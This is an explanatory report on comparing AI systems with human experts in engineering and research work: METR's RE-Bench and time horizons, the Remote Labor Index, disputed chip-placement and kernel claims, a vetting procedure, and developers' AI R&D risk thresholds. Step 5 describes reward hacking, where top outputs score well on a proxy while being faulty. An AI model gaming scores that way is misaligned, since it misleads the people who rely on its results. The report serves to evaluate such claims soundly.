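RE-Bench contains seven tasks in machine-learning engineering, including speeding up a script that fine-tunes a language model, writing a fast GPU kernel, repairing a damaged model, and using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. METR recruited 61 experts from its staff's professional contacts, job applicants and graduate students. The experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

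Everyone starts from a working but mediocre solution, and METR puts the results on a common scale:

**score = (result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result)**

The reference result comes from a strong solution that METR prepared. Suppose the starting solution answers 20% of a set of questions correctly and the reference answers 60%. A participant who reaches 50% scores 0.75, and one who reaches 70% scores 1.25. The experts scored above zero in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24%, so the tasks were hard but feasible in a day.

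| Total time per task | Higher score | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | AI | 4 times the experts' score |
| 8 hours | Experts | narrow |
| 32 hours | Experts | 2 times AI's score |

The AI agents initially scored well above the human experts because they could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast. One agent wrote a faster GPU kernel than any of the experts did. But the agents gained less from extra time, so the experts overtook them shortly before eight hours and then widened their lead.

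The ratio between two scores can overstate the difference in performance. In the invented example, a solution that answers 25% of the questions correctly scores 0.125 and one that answers 40% correctly scores 0.5, so the score quadruples with only 1.6 times as many correct answers.

The experts' two-hour scores come from partway through eight-hour attempts, when they may still have been reading code and setting up experiments. They would have looked for quick gains if they'd had only two hours, so AI's early lead is probably exaggerated.

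The 32-hour human scores are the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. An engineer with four days could build on the first day's work and might do better than the best of four people who each start from nothing. METR also split the AI's hours into separate runs, some only half an hour long, and kept the best result.

### METR's results in November 2026

Two years later, experts have largely lost their advantage on this kind of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This is good evidence of superhuman performance on some of those tasks, but the people tested weren't necessarily the best in their fields.

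The report also updates METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced. METR times people with relevant expertise on each task, then measures how AI's success rate changes as that time increases. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model has a time horizon of eight hours if it completes 90% of the tasks that take a skilled person one hour, 50% of those that take eight hours and 20% of those that take thirty.

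The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

A model with a 27-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours. Those hours indicate only how hard the tasks are, and the model might finish one in an hour. The horizon therefore doesn't show that the model beats a person who has 27 hours. Time horizons are useful for tracking progress, but an equal-budget test is more useful for comparing how well people and models do the work.

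The horizon also depends on how METR handles the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) notes that the original analysis averaged only the successful attempts and treated the average as exact. People who fail a task might have needed much longer to finish it, so leaving them out makes the task look easier than it is. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

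Differences between people matter even more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the evidence for rapid progress is much stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon.

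ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger engineers. If METR did, the hardest tasks would seem easier, compared with the other tasks, than they really are. Newer models would then get too little credit for solving them, and the true doubling time would be even shorter.

#### Why measurement is getting harder

Kinniment and colleagues also say these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One obstacle is that human time is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, or over $300 an hour. METR can estimate how long a task would take people instead of timing them, but then there is no direct comparison between people and AI.

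Another obstacle is that a program can check whether code runs faster but not whether a research idea is good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but outperforming people at optimisation is poor evidence that they are better at deciding what to optimise.

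In chip design, macro placement resembles METR's optimisation tasks because a program can score each layout. Choosing a chip's architecture calls for more judgement, partly because engineers have to guess which programs customers will run in several years.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents' work with commissions that professionals had already completed. It covers much more design work than METR's tests, including architecture, product design and computer-aided design. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The agent gets the client's instructions and input files and must produce everything the client ordered. In one project, it must redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape and deliver a 3D model and realistic images.

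The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5 hours. The average price was $633 and the median was $200.

#### How the judging works

Three people judge whether each AI deliverable meets the instructions at least as well as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass by majority vote. A tie with the professional counts as a pass, so the rate includes projects where the AI did no better.

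The judges know which deliverable is the professional's because they use it as the reference, which could bias them. In Google's blind study, by contrast, engineers ranked anonymous layouts. Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but they would have agreed often even by chance, because nearly every deliverable failed in 2025. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% would agree about 94% of the time. If each accepted a random 41%, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so a new agreement figure would be much more informative.

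Human judging takes 11 minutes on average, so an automated judge is appealing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that was tuned to match human decisions on older models and then applied to two newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges passed 6.3%. It also passed more than twice as much of Opus 4.8's work as human judges did.

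One project shows why judging the work is difficult. GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic images of it. The image looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude. A judge had to open the model in the right software to notice its poor quality.

#### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

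Better models explain only part of the rise to 15.8%, because the testers also worked harder at elicitation (getting a system's best performance in a test). According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original spending limit was $30 per project. By July 2026 it was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other new models. Each agent also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised its work until it was good enough or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this loop improved the results but doesn't say by how much. Running an older model with the new set-up would show how much of the rise came from the models.

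The first figure published for Fable 5 was slightly higher, at 16.1%. 凤凰网 reports that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Counting the other 22 as failures would have lowered the rate to 14.6%, so the interruption made little difference.

A second freelancer wouldn't pass every project either, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean 41.3% of the way to human performance. If two equally good freelancers did the same project, each would have at least a 50% chance of matching or beating the other, since ties count, so 41.3% should be compared with a figure between 50% and 100%. But the reference work went through a quality check, so an ordinary freelancer might score lower. Researchers could get a proper human score by hiring a second professional for a few dozen projects and hiding who did what from the judges.

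The projects also show that time horizons may not work well for design. On METR's software tasks, AI usually does worse on tasks that take people longer. In the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a professional can sometimes do quickly. A 27-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't mean AI can do 27 hours of an architect's or a chip designer's work.

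### Choosing the people

A test can give different answers depending on whether it compares AI with average professionals, the best experts or a team with good tools. The average price in the Remote Labor Index works out at about $22 an hour, while METR paid its RE-Bench experts about $1,855 per attempt, or $232 an hour. Pay isn't a reliable measure of skill, and wages vary between countries, but it would be unwise to treat these groups as the same human baseline.

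The freelancers had completed 89 previous jobs on average, and most had done the work for real clients. They had more reason to do it well than people who answer test questions for a few dollars. But a freelancer on a $200 job has little reason to keep improving the design once the client is happy. Google's chip engineers also stopped when their layouts met the requirements. To support a claim about the best that people can do, testers should keep paying for better results until the participants stop improving.

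Familiarity with a project can matter as much as skill. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix problems in its code. A model could therefore be much faster than a skilled newcomer but still slower than the person who normally does the job. Likewise, for OpenAI's work on AMD's processors, the engineers who had refined those circuits for years would be a much stronger baseline than equally talented engineers new to them.

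Epoch AI, a research group, judges models by the standards it expects of its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on real tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including those two, and found that none met the standard for an employee. This doesn't contradict METR's results. Epoch's tasks require models to gather a lot of context, and a model can beat skilled people at optimisation but still fall short of an employee who knows how the organisation works.

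Most engineers now have AI tools, so a test against people without them may be out of date. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of people working with AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Adding a group without AI, and AI agents without people, would show how much the people and the AI each contribute.

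Published guidance covers some of these choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report the participants' qualifications and what resources they could use, such as the internet. It also asks developers to justify their measure of human performance, unless it is the average or the same measure they use for AI. Under this rule, developers could compare the best of an AI's twenty attempts with the average score of people who each get one attempt, without having to justify it. That comparison heavily favours AI, so engineering tests need a stricter rule. If a human test isn't feasible, *STREAM* asks developers to explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

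Few developers report this much. The *HumanVQA* audit included 49 benchmark reports with a human baseline. Of these, 47 gave a numerical score, but only one stated the screen resolution, even though the tests involved looking at images.

### Equal hours, equal money or equal attempts

RE-Bench gave people and AI equal hours, which makes sense when the deadline matters most. The experts were only narrowly ahead when both sides had eight hours. An eight-hour AI run cost about $123 in model fees, so the price of one expert's attempt would have paid for 15 runs, or 120 hours of AI work. With equal money, AI would probably have won, even in 2024.

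The 32-hour score is the best of four experts' attempts, which together cost as much as about 60 AI runs. It is harder to say who would have scored higher if that much had been spent on AI, because at 32 hours AI had only half the experts' score and was improving slowly. These figures also leave out the cost of graphics processors. If renting them cost a hypothetical $100 per attempt, an AI run would cost $223 and an expert's attempt $1,955, so the expert's attempt would cost about 9 times as much instead of 15.

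The cost should also include failed attempts, as in compute accounting for AlphaChip. The Remote Labor Index's measure of savings counts AI costs only for successful projects. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each success would have cost $949, more than the average professional's price. With the same spending and a 41.3% success rate, each success would have cost $363. Actual costs should be lower, because the testers chose a limit that most projects wouldn't reach.

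Even $363 isn't necessarily a bargain, because AI may succeed mainly on cheap projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but those projects accounted for only 1.2% of the total value. A client would also have to check each deliverable and hire a professional whenever AI failed.

Giving people and AI the same number of attempts is fairest when it takes a lot of work to tell a good result from a bad one. In most RE-Bench tasks, a program scores each solution, so making many attempts and keeping the best takes almost no effort. In chip placement, the proxy cost is just as easy to compute but predicts timing poorly. To find the best of 100 layouts produced by an AI system, a company would have to take all 100 through routing. If it can route only five, the engineers should get five attempts as well.

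## What the cases have in common and how to vet a new claim

In most of the cases so far, the AI system produced something that worked, and people argued about what its developers had compared it with.

| Claim | Baseline | Measure | Budget | Who could test it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip's layouts match or beat engineers' | Engineers, RePlAce, annealing | Chip metrics, or proxy cost for annealing | 6 hours, plus pre-training | Google on TPU blocks, anyone on public designs | Lost to annealing and commercial software on most public designs |
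| Sakana's kernels are 10 to 100 times faster | PyTorch | Running time | About $15 per kernel | Anyone | Largest speedups were false |
| A neural network matches or beats existing solvers | One slow older algorithm | Size of independent set | Unequal | Anyone | A greedy rule did better |
| Machine learning solves fluid equations faster (76 papers) | Standard solvers | Speed or computation | Often unequal accuracy | Specialists | 79% had a weak baseline |
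| AlphaEvolve beats Strassen's matrix method | Strassen's 49 multiplications | Number of multiplications | Not part of the claim | Anyone | Correct, but older methods need 48 or fewer in a broader setting |
| OpenAI's models shrink Jalapeño's circuits | Earlier versions of the circuits | Area after synthesis | Undisclosed | OpenAI | Circuits work, no comparison with the best ready-made ones |
| OpenAI's models improve AMD's circuits by up to 14% | AMD's own circuits | Power, speed and area | Under five months, attempts undisclosed | OpenAI and AMD | AMD adopted some, typical gain unknown |
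| Redwood has 3.4 times the performance per watt | Nvidia's Jetson | Projected speed and power | No shared budget | Architect Labs | Works on an FPGA, power unmeasured |
| Frostbite has 4.59 times the performance per watt | Unnamed processor core | Modelled power | No shared budget | Architect Labs | 3.83 times on held-out programs |
| AI outscores experts in two hours (RE-Bench) | Paid experts | Score on research tasks | Equal hours | METR | True at 2 hours, false at 8 and 32 in 2024 |
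| AI completes 41.3% of freelance projects | Professionals' finished work | Judges' acceptance | Unequal | The index's testers | No score for a second professional |

The claims were disputed for different reasons. Sakana's largest speedups were measurement errors that disappeared with a better test program. The neural network for independent sets and most of the fluid papers were compared against weak baselines, and it took specialists to notice. AlphaChip's proxy cost diverged from chip quality on designs such as BlackParrot. The data behind Google's own claim is unavailable, as is the data behind OpenAI's work with AMD. AlphaEvolve's algorithm is correct, but its developers described the record too broadly.

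How long a dispute lasted seems to have depended mostly on whether outsiders could get the outputs. Outsiders found Sakana's error within days and the older matrix methods within a week. Google released most of the code for AlphaChip, but that dispute has lasted more than five years because the layouts and the chip blocks they belong to are still secret.

### A vetting procedure

Testers should complete the first four steps before anyone sees a result, because afterwards both sides know which choices favour them.

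#### 1. Fix the exact claim

A reviewer can write the claim as one sentence that names the task, measure, budget, range of cases and baseline, then email the developers to ask whether they agree with it. For AlphaEvolve, the sentence could be "This method multiplies two 4 by 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's algorithm, and it also works when the entries are matrix blocks."

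Phrases such as "up to", "comparable" and "in this setting" are warning signs, because readers can easily take them to mean more than the evidence supports. If the developers won't confirm any version of the claim, testers should assess the narrowest one.

#### 2. Let critics propose the baselines

Developers usually know their own system much better than the older methods they compare it with, so specialists in those methods should choose which ones to test and with what settings. A deadline and a limit of one program per specialist would keep the comparison from continuing indefinitely.

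Reviewers should compare an AI system with programs from the time of the claim to test whether the claim was true then, and with current programs to decide what a company should use now. Cheng and colleagues mixed the two approaches. They left out two placement programs because these came out after the *Nature* paper, but they used a 2024 version of RePlAce.

The most common sign of failure is a comparison between a carefully tuned new system and a rival left on default settings. The easiest check is to run the simplest existing method first. For independent sets, this check required a laptop and a three-line rule.

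#### 3. Choose the final measures in advance

The plan should name one main measure and say how large a difference counts as a win. For macro placement, the measure should be taken after routing. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) introduces a benchmark of eight open designs that keeps everything except the macro placement fixed, so that any difference in the finished chip comes from the macros' positions and orientations.

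*See it to Place it* (2026) objects that final metrics mix placement quality with the effects of later design steps. This is true, but sending every layout through the same later steps removes much of the problem, and the paper does this for four designs.

The computation required is a bigger obstacle. *MAGE* (2026) ranks its candidate layouts by wire length after a quick early routing pass, because full routing would make each round of its search take about ten times as much computation. A sensible compromise is to let each method use any proxy during its search, and fully route only the submitted layout.

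Testers should be suspicious if a paper uses different measures to compare the AI with different rivals. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov points out that the *Nature* paper gave chip metrics for the engineers and RePlAce but not for simulated annealing.

#### 4. Equalise and disclose the budgets

For iterative programs, Markov also sensibly requires a fair comparison to show better quality in equal time or equal quality in less time. The number of attempts also matters. Suppose two programs are equally good, but the developer runs one eight times on each chip and keeps the best layout, while running the other only once. Each of the nine layouts is equally likely to be the best, so the program with eight runs will win on about eight chips out of nine.

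One contest builds the budget into the score. Xilinx's *Agentic FPGA Backend Optimization Competition* asks AI agents to speed up circuits on FPGAs, and scores each result as:

**score = gain − 0.1 × gain × cost − 0.1 × gain × hours**

The gain is in megahertz, and the cost is what the agent spent on language models, in dollars. An agent that gains 50 MHz for $2 in one hour scores 50 − 10 − 5 = 35. The formula penalizes brute force, but it is crude, since spending $10 cancels any gain and the team's spending on developing the agent isn't counted.

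A running time with no description of the hardware is a sign of failure. Publishing the cloud bill and the number of attempts for every method usually fixes this.

#### 5. Inspect the outputs for reward hacking

The best-scoring outputs need the closest checking because they are the most likely to be faulty, as with Sakana's kernels. In Partcl and Hudson River Trading's *macro place challenge 2026*, the placement contest that team Archgen won, one entry reported an average proxy cost of 1.33, better than RePlAce's 1.46. However, its layouts contained 1,939 overlaps between macros, and the organisers disqualified it.

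The cause can be innocent. In *How team Archgen Ranked First*, naveenvenkat explains that some of the team's layouts looked legal in its own calculations but could overlap once the official scorer rounded the positions, so the team had to add small gaps.

A gain larger than the hardware allows is the clearest sign that something is wrong. In many fields, an expert should need a day or less to read the ten best outputs and check them with a program that the developers didn't write.

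#### 6. Repeat the runs

On the 7-nanometre Ariane, total negative slack averaged 160 nanoseconds over nine runs of AlphaChip without pre-training and 94 nanoseconds over ten runs of annealing. The gap of 66 nanoseconds is about 2.1 times its standard error (the typical error in such a difference), so it is probably real. A comparison of one run of each could easily have given the opposite result.

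Randomness can also come from a preparatory step. When Cheng and colleagues changed only the random seed of the program that groups cells into clusters, annealing's worst negative slack was between 95 and 104 picoseconds for four seeds and 398 picoseconds for the fifth.

Programs that have no seed and always give the same answer for the same input still need repeat runs, with tiny changes to the input. Shifting the clock period by one picosecond is enough to change the output of RePlAce or Cadence's placer, but the San Diego team didn't measure how much the results varied.

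If the winner's margin is smaller than the spread between runs, the result is a tie. Five runs of each method on the smallest test case usually give a rough idea of the spread.

#### 7. Test on unseen cases

Outsiders should choose the test cases after the developers have frozen the program. In the placement contest, by contrast, all 17 circuits in the first stage were public, and Archgen kept a change only if it improved the average over those same circuits. Its program may do just as well on new circuits, but the ranking doesn't measure that.

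Pre-trained models raise the further problem of data leakage, as in Markov's complaint about AlphaChip.

A large drop in performance on new cases is a sign of failure, though the new cases may be harder. TechSpot's figures for Frostbite are consistent with either explanation. The easiest check is to create a few cases after the model's release and run both the model and the baseline on them.

#### 8. Have outsiders run the test

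Developers can report wrong scores without intending to deceive. In mid-May 2026, the contest's leaderboard listed both a self-reported and a verified score for nine current entries. The two scores were within 1% for five entries, while the verified score was better for three and 13% worse for one. An earlier version of another entry scored 15% worse when verified than its team had reported.

Outsiders can also have a commercial interest in the results. ChipAgents, which sells AI tools for chip design, co-wrote the benchmark on which the best agent scored 16.6%, according to The Information. That doesn't make the score wrong, but a low score suggests there is plenty of room for a specialist's product.

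Nobody should rely on a headline number for an important decision if only the method's developers have obtained it. A full replication may be too expensive, but rerunning a random tenth of the cases is often enough to catch a serious error. The San Diego team made its annealing program easy to rerun by packaging it with everything it needs, and the program produces identical layouts on different machines.

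### What Google's blind study could show

In Google's blind study of 20 TPU blocks, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1. A sign test calculates how often such a lopsided score would occur if the two methods were equally good and each block were a coin toss. It excludes ties because they favour neither method.

Without its three ties, the first comparison has 17 blocks, and there are 2^17 = 131,072 possible patterns of wins and losses. AlphaChip wins at least 13 blocks in 3,214 of them. Doubling this number, to include equally lopsided wins for the commercial tool, gives:

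**2 × 3,214 ÷ 131,072 = 0.049**

For 15 to 1, the same calculation gives 2 × 17 ÷ 65,536 = 0.0005.

| | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip's wins and losses | 13 to 4 | 15 to 1 |
| Chance of so lopsided a score if equally good | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| The same, if one win had been a loss | 14% | 0.4% |
| Plausible range for AlphaChip's true win rate (95% confidence) | 50% to 93% | 70% to almost 100% |

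The second result is strong. The first is borderline, because a different ranking of one block would have made it unremarkable.

Both calculations assume that the blocks are independent and the contest was fair. If several blocks were near copies of each other, the study contained less evidence than 20 blocks suggest. Crashed runs would matter more. In the earlier example, seven of AlphaChip's wins came from a rival that failed to finish. Without those wins, 13 to 4 becomes 6 to 4, and a fair coin would produce a score at least that lopsided 75% of the time. A coin toss is also the wrong comparison if, as Chatterjee alleges, the developers customised AlphaChip for each block but did not do the same for its rivals.

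If Google published the metrics for every layout, the settings, the running times and a list of failed runs, and those records showed that the comparison was fair, the study would be good evidence that AlphaChip produced better layouts than the second tool on TPU blocks in May 2020. It would be moderate evidence that AlphaChip also produced better layouts than the first tool.

A sign test still couldn't show how much better the layouts were, since it counts a win by 0.1% the same as a win by 20%. It also couldn't show how AlphaChip would do on other companies' chips or against today's software. Goldie and colleagues say that AlphaChip came first more often than the human experts but give no score for that comparison, so the test can't be applied to it. This omission matters most for the claim that AlphaChip is superhuman, and they could fix it by adding one line of numbers.

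### Testing systems that companies keep secret

A company can often protect its secrets and still allow a useful test. The simplest way is to run the secret program privately on public cases and publish the outputs, which anyone can then score. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, told Communications of the ACM that chip designers have public benchmarks for this reason: "Everybody has a secret sauce." But outsiders still can't check how many attempts the company made or whether it had trained the program on those cases.

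If the test cases are secret as well, an independent laboratory can run everything on its own machines and publish only the comparison. SemiAnalysis's test of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip was fairly close to this, although it took place with OpenAI's engineers. The placement contest went further by cutting programs off from the internet while they ran. One entry couldn't run under this rule because it relied on cloud servers, and an AI model that runs only on its developer's computers would have the same problem.

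The laboratory can also keep sensitive figures private by publishing only relative results. For the 12-nanometre designs, Cheng and colleagues gave power and wire length relative to AlphaChip's, and timing relative to an undisclosed clock period. Goldie and colleagues had complained about similar scaling in the 2023 study, because even an outsider with access to the same technology couldn't compare results directly. For TPU blocks, relative results from a laboratory would be much better than what is public now, but readers would have to trust the laboratory.

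Open contests require less trust. DeepMind demonstrated the accuracy of AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, in a contest whose organisers withheld the correct answers, and did so before releasing the code. In Communications of the ACM, Markov contrasts this with AlphaChip.

Many of the placement contest's rules were good. Every program got the same machine and one hour per circuit. Archgen placed first on proxy cost, but under the rules the top seven entries also competed on timing and area after a complete layout, with one or two hidden designs among the test circuits. The results of that second stage don't appear to be public.

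However, the contest's rules banned proprietary placement tools and required winners to release their code. Cadence's placer, the strongest program in the San Diego tests, therefore couldn't enter. AlphaChip could have entered, but it would have had only one graphics processor for one hour, far less than Google gives it. The program that wins such a contest may not be the best one for a company with more time and hardware.

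Blind ranking works well when experts have to weigh several measures against each other, as the engineers did in Google's study. It prevents them from favouring a method they like. It doesn't correct for an unfair choice of blocks, settings or attempts, so the earlier steps still have to come first.

A joint protocol is probably the best option for a dispute as bitter as this one. Both sides would sign an agreement on the blocks, the program versions, the budgets, the main measure and which results would count as a win for each side. Each side would tune its own program, a third party would run both, and everyone would agree in advance to publish the results.

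The "reconciliation" study that Chatterjee describes is the nearest precedent, but it remained internal to Google. The San Diego team also consulted Google engineers at length. Markov writes that the engineers raised no objections, which contradicts Goldie and colleagues' account. A signed protocol would have prevented this disagreement.

The main limit of joint protocols is that both sides have to want one. Google already uses AlphaChip and has little to gain from a test it might lose. A journal or a large customer is in a better position to insist on a joint protocol before accepting the paper or buying the product.

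### What critics owe

A replication has to use the method at full strength, with the recommended settings, the pre-trained model if there is one, enough computing power, and training that continues until the results stop improving. Critics who lack the resources for this can still publish a useful test, but they should say that they tested a reduced version.

Developers have to say what full strength is, or they can blame any failure on something the critics left out. The dispute over pre-training shows the risk, since Google's published instructions had described training without it. A fair rule would have critics follow the published instructions, send the developers their set-up before the final runs, and allow one round of corrections. Goldie and colleagues say they learned of the 2023 study only after it came out and would gladly have helped fix its problems.

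Critics should put comparable effort into tuning the AI method and the baseline. A team that spends months improving simulated annealing but runs AlphaChip on standard settings risks underrating AlphaChip, the reverse of the weak-baseline error.

Critics also need to share their data. Goldie and colleagues say they asked the San Diego team more than ten times for the circuit files behind its 45-nanometre results and never received them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can regenerate the clustered circuits from their 2023 study, because the clustering program was random and took no seed. They fixed this in their update more than two years later.

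Disclosure should cover jobs, rival products, lawsuits and authorship of any study under discussion. It should also cover the source of any numbers, because several critics can share one source. In *Communications of the ACM*, Madden says RePlAce beats Google's method by 30% to 35% on wiring, and Markov says Google's method takes 32 hours while a commercial tool takes three minutes. Both used the San Diego team's results, so a reader should count the two claims as one piece of evidence.

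Finally, critics shouldn't claim more than their own tests support. Markov writes that "it is safe to conclude that no important achievement occurred", but the public tests didn't cover Google's own blocks.

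## What the cases mean for capability thresholds

Readers who follow these eight steps are unlikely to believe in a capability that doesn't exist. A developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards must also avoid missing a capability that does exist. The developer may have only weeks to decide whether to release the model, while chip designers can argue about AlphaChip for years.

The thresholds closest to engineering design concern AI research and development (AI R&D). A model that could do the work of AI researchers, or greatly speed it up, might help build stronger models faster than anyone could learn to control them.

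### Thresholds at three developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which means that the pace of AI progress has doubled and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. The new pace must be at least twice what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and at least twice the fastest pace it sustained without such help over three or more model generations.

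Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain in total. A year at double pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a "superhuman research-scientist", or if it has produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept that up for several months. OpenAI won't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI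 was going to rewrite its safety rules, so these definitions may change.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically.

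| Developer | Threshold based on comparison with people | Threshold based on effects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaces all its researchers and research engineers | Progress at 2 times the old pace |
| OpenAI (High) | Equals a strong engineer assisting every researcher | None |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Superhuman research scientist | Progress at 5 times the 2024 pace |
| Google DeepMind | Replaces any one of its AI research teams | Progress "substantially" faster |

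These differences can change whether a threshold is met. A developer progressing at 2.5 times its old pace would exceed Anthropic's threshold but be only halfway to OpenAI's Critical level, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether 2.5 times is substantial.

### How Anthropic has judged its models

Anthropic used to rely heavily on tests with a pass mark. One of them measures how much a model can speed up kernel code. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a speedup of 427x, above the 300x that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic still judged the model to be below the threshold. That was reasonable, because a speedup depends on how slow the starting code is, and writing kernels is a small part of research. By August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task tests had saturated,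 meaning that models scored so well that the tests could no longer distinguish between them.

Anthropic also surveyed its staff about what the models could do. In May 2026 METR reviewed a risk report that relied on such a survey and concluded that the results provided little evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, because other evidence supported it.

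To assess Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined task tests, another survey and examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's researchers. It gave the most weight to its daily experience with the model, which didn't seem close to replacing those researchers. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 "well below" its human engineers and said METR's testing was consistent with this. METR had concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But METR also said its 38 tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. On their own, the test results would probably also have been consistent with a somewhat stronger model.

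The most recent evidence comes from a direct measurement of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. From August to October 2026, a METR team examined the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The team relied partly on AECI, an Anthropic index that combines many benchmark scores into one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did in the previous 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

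In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later and decided that it did not trigger the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major system cards, objected strongly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), citing METR's estimate. Cotra thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold already (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

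### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was lowest, at 25%, for writing the code that serves models to users and highest, at 79%, for monitoring training runs. The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

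These figures cover real work, which is a big advantage over a benchmark. But the researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. If they began handing over harder tasks, the rate would understate the agents' improvement. A completion rate also can't show whether OpenAI has reached High, which depends on how much more the researchers achieve. Two months earlier, OpenAI had said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". An intern is presumably less useful than a mid-career engineer, but thousands of interns working all night might be at least as useful.

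In October 2026 Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. According to FutureSearch, the model card lists both thresholds as not reached.

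Anthropic and Google DeepMind may both be right, since one company can automate its research sooner than another. But each chose its own index, baseline and explanation, so the two conclusions aren't directly comparable.

### Familiar problems: baselines, proxies and compute

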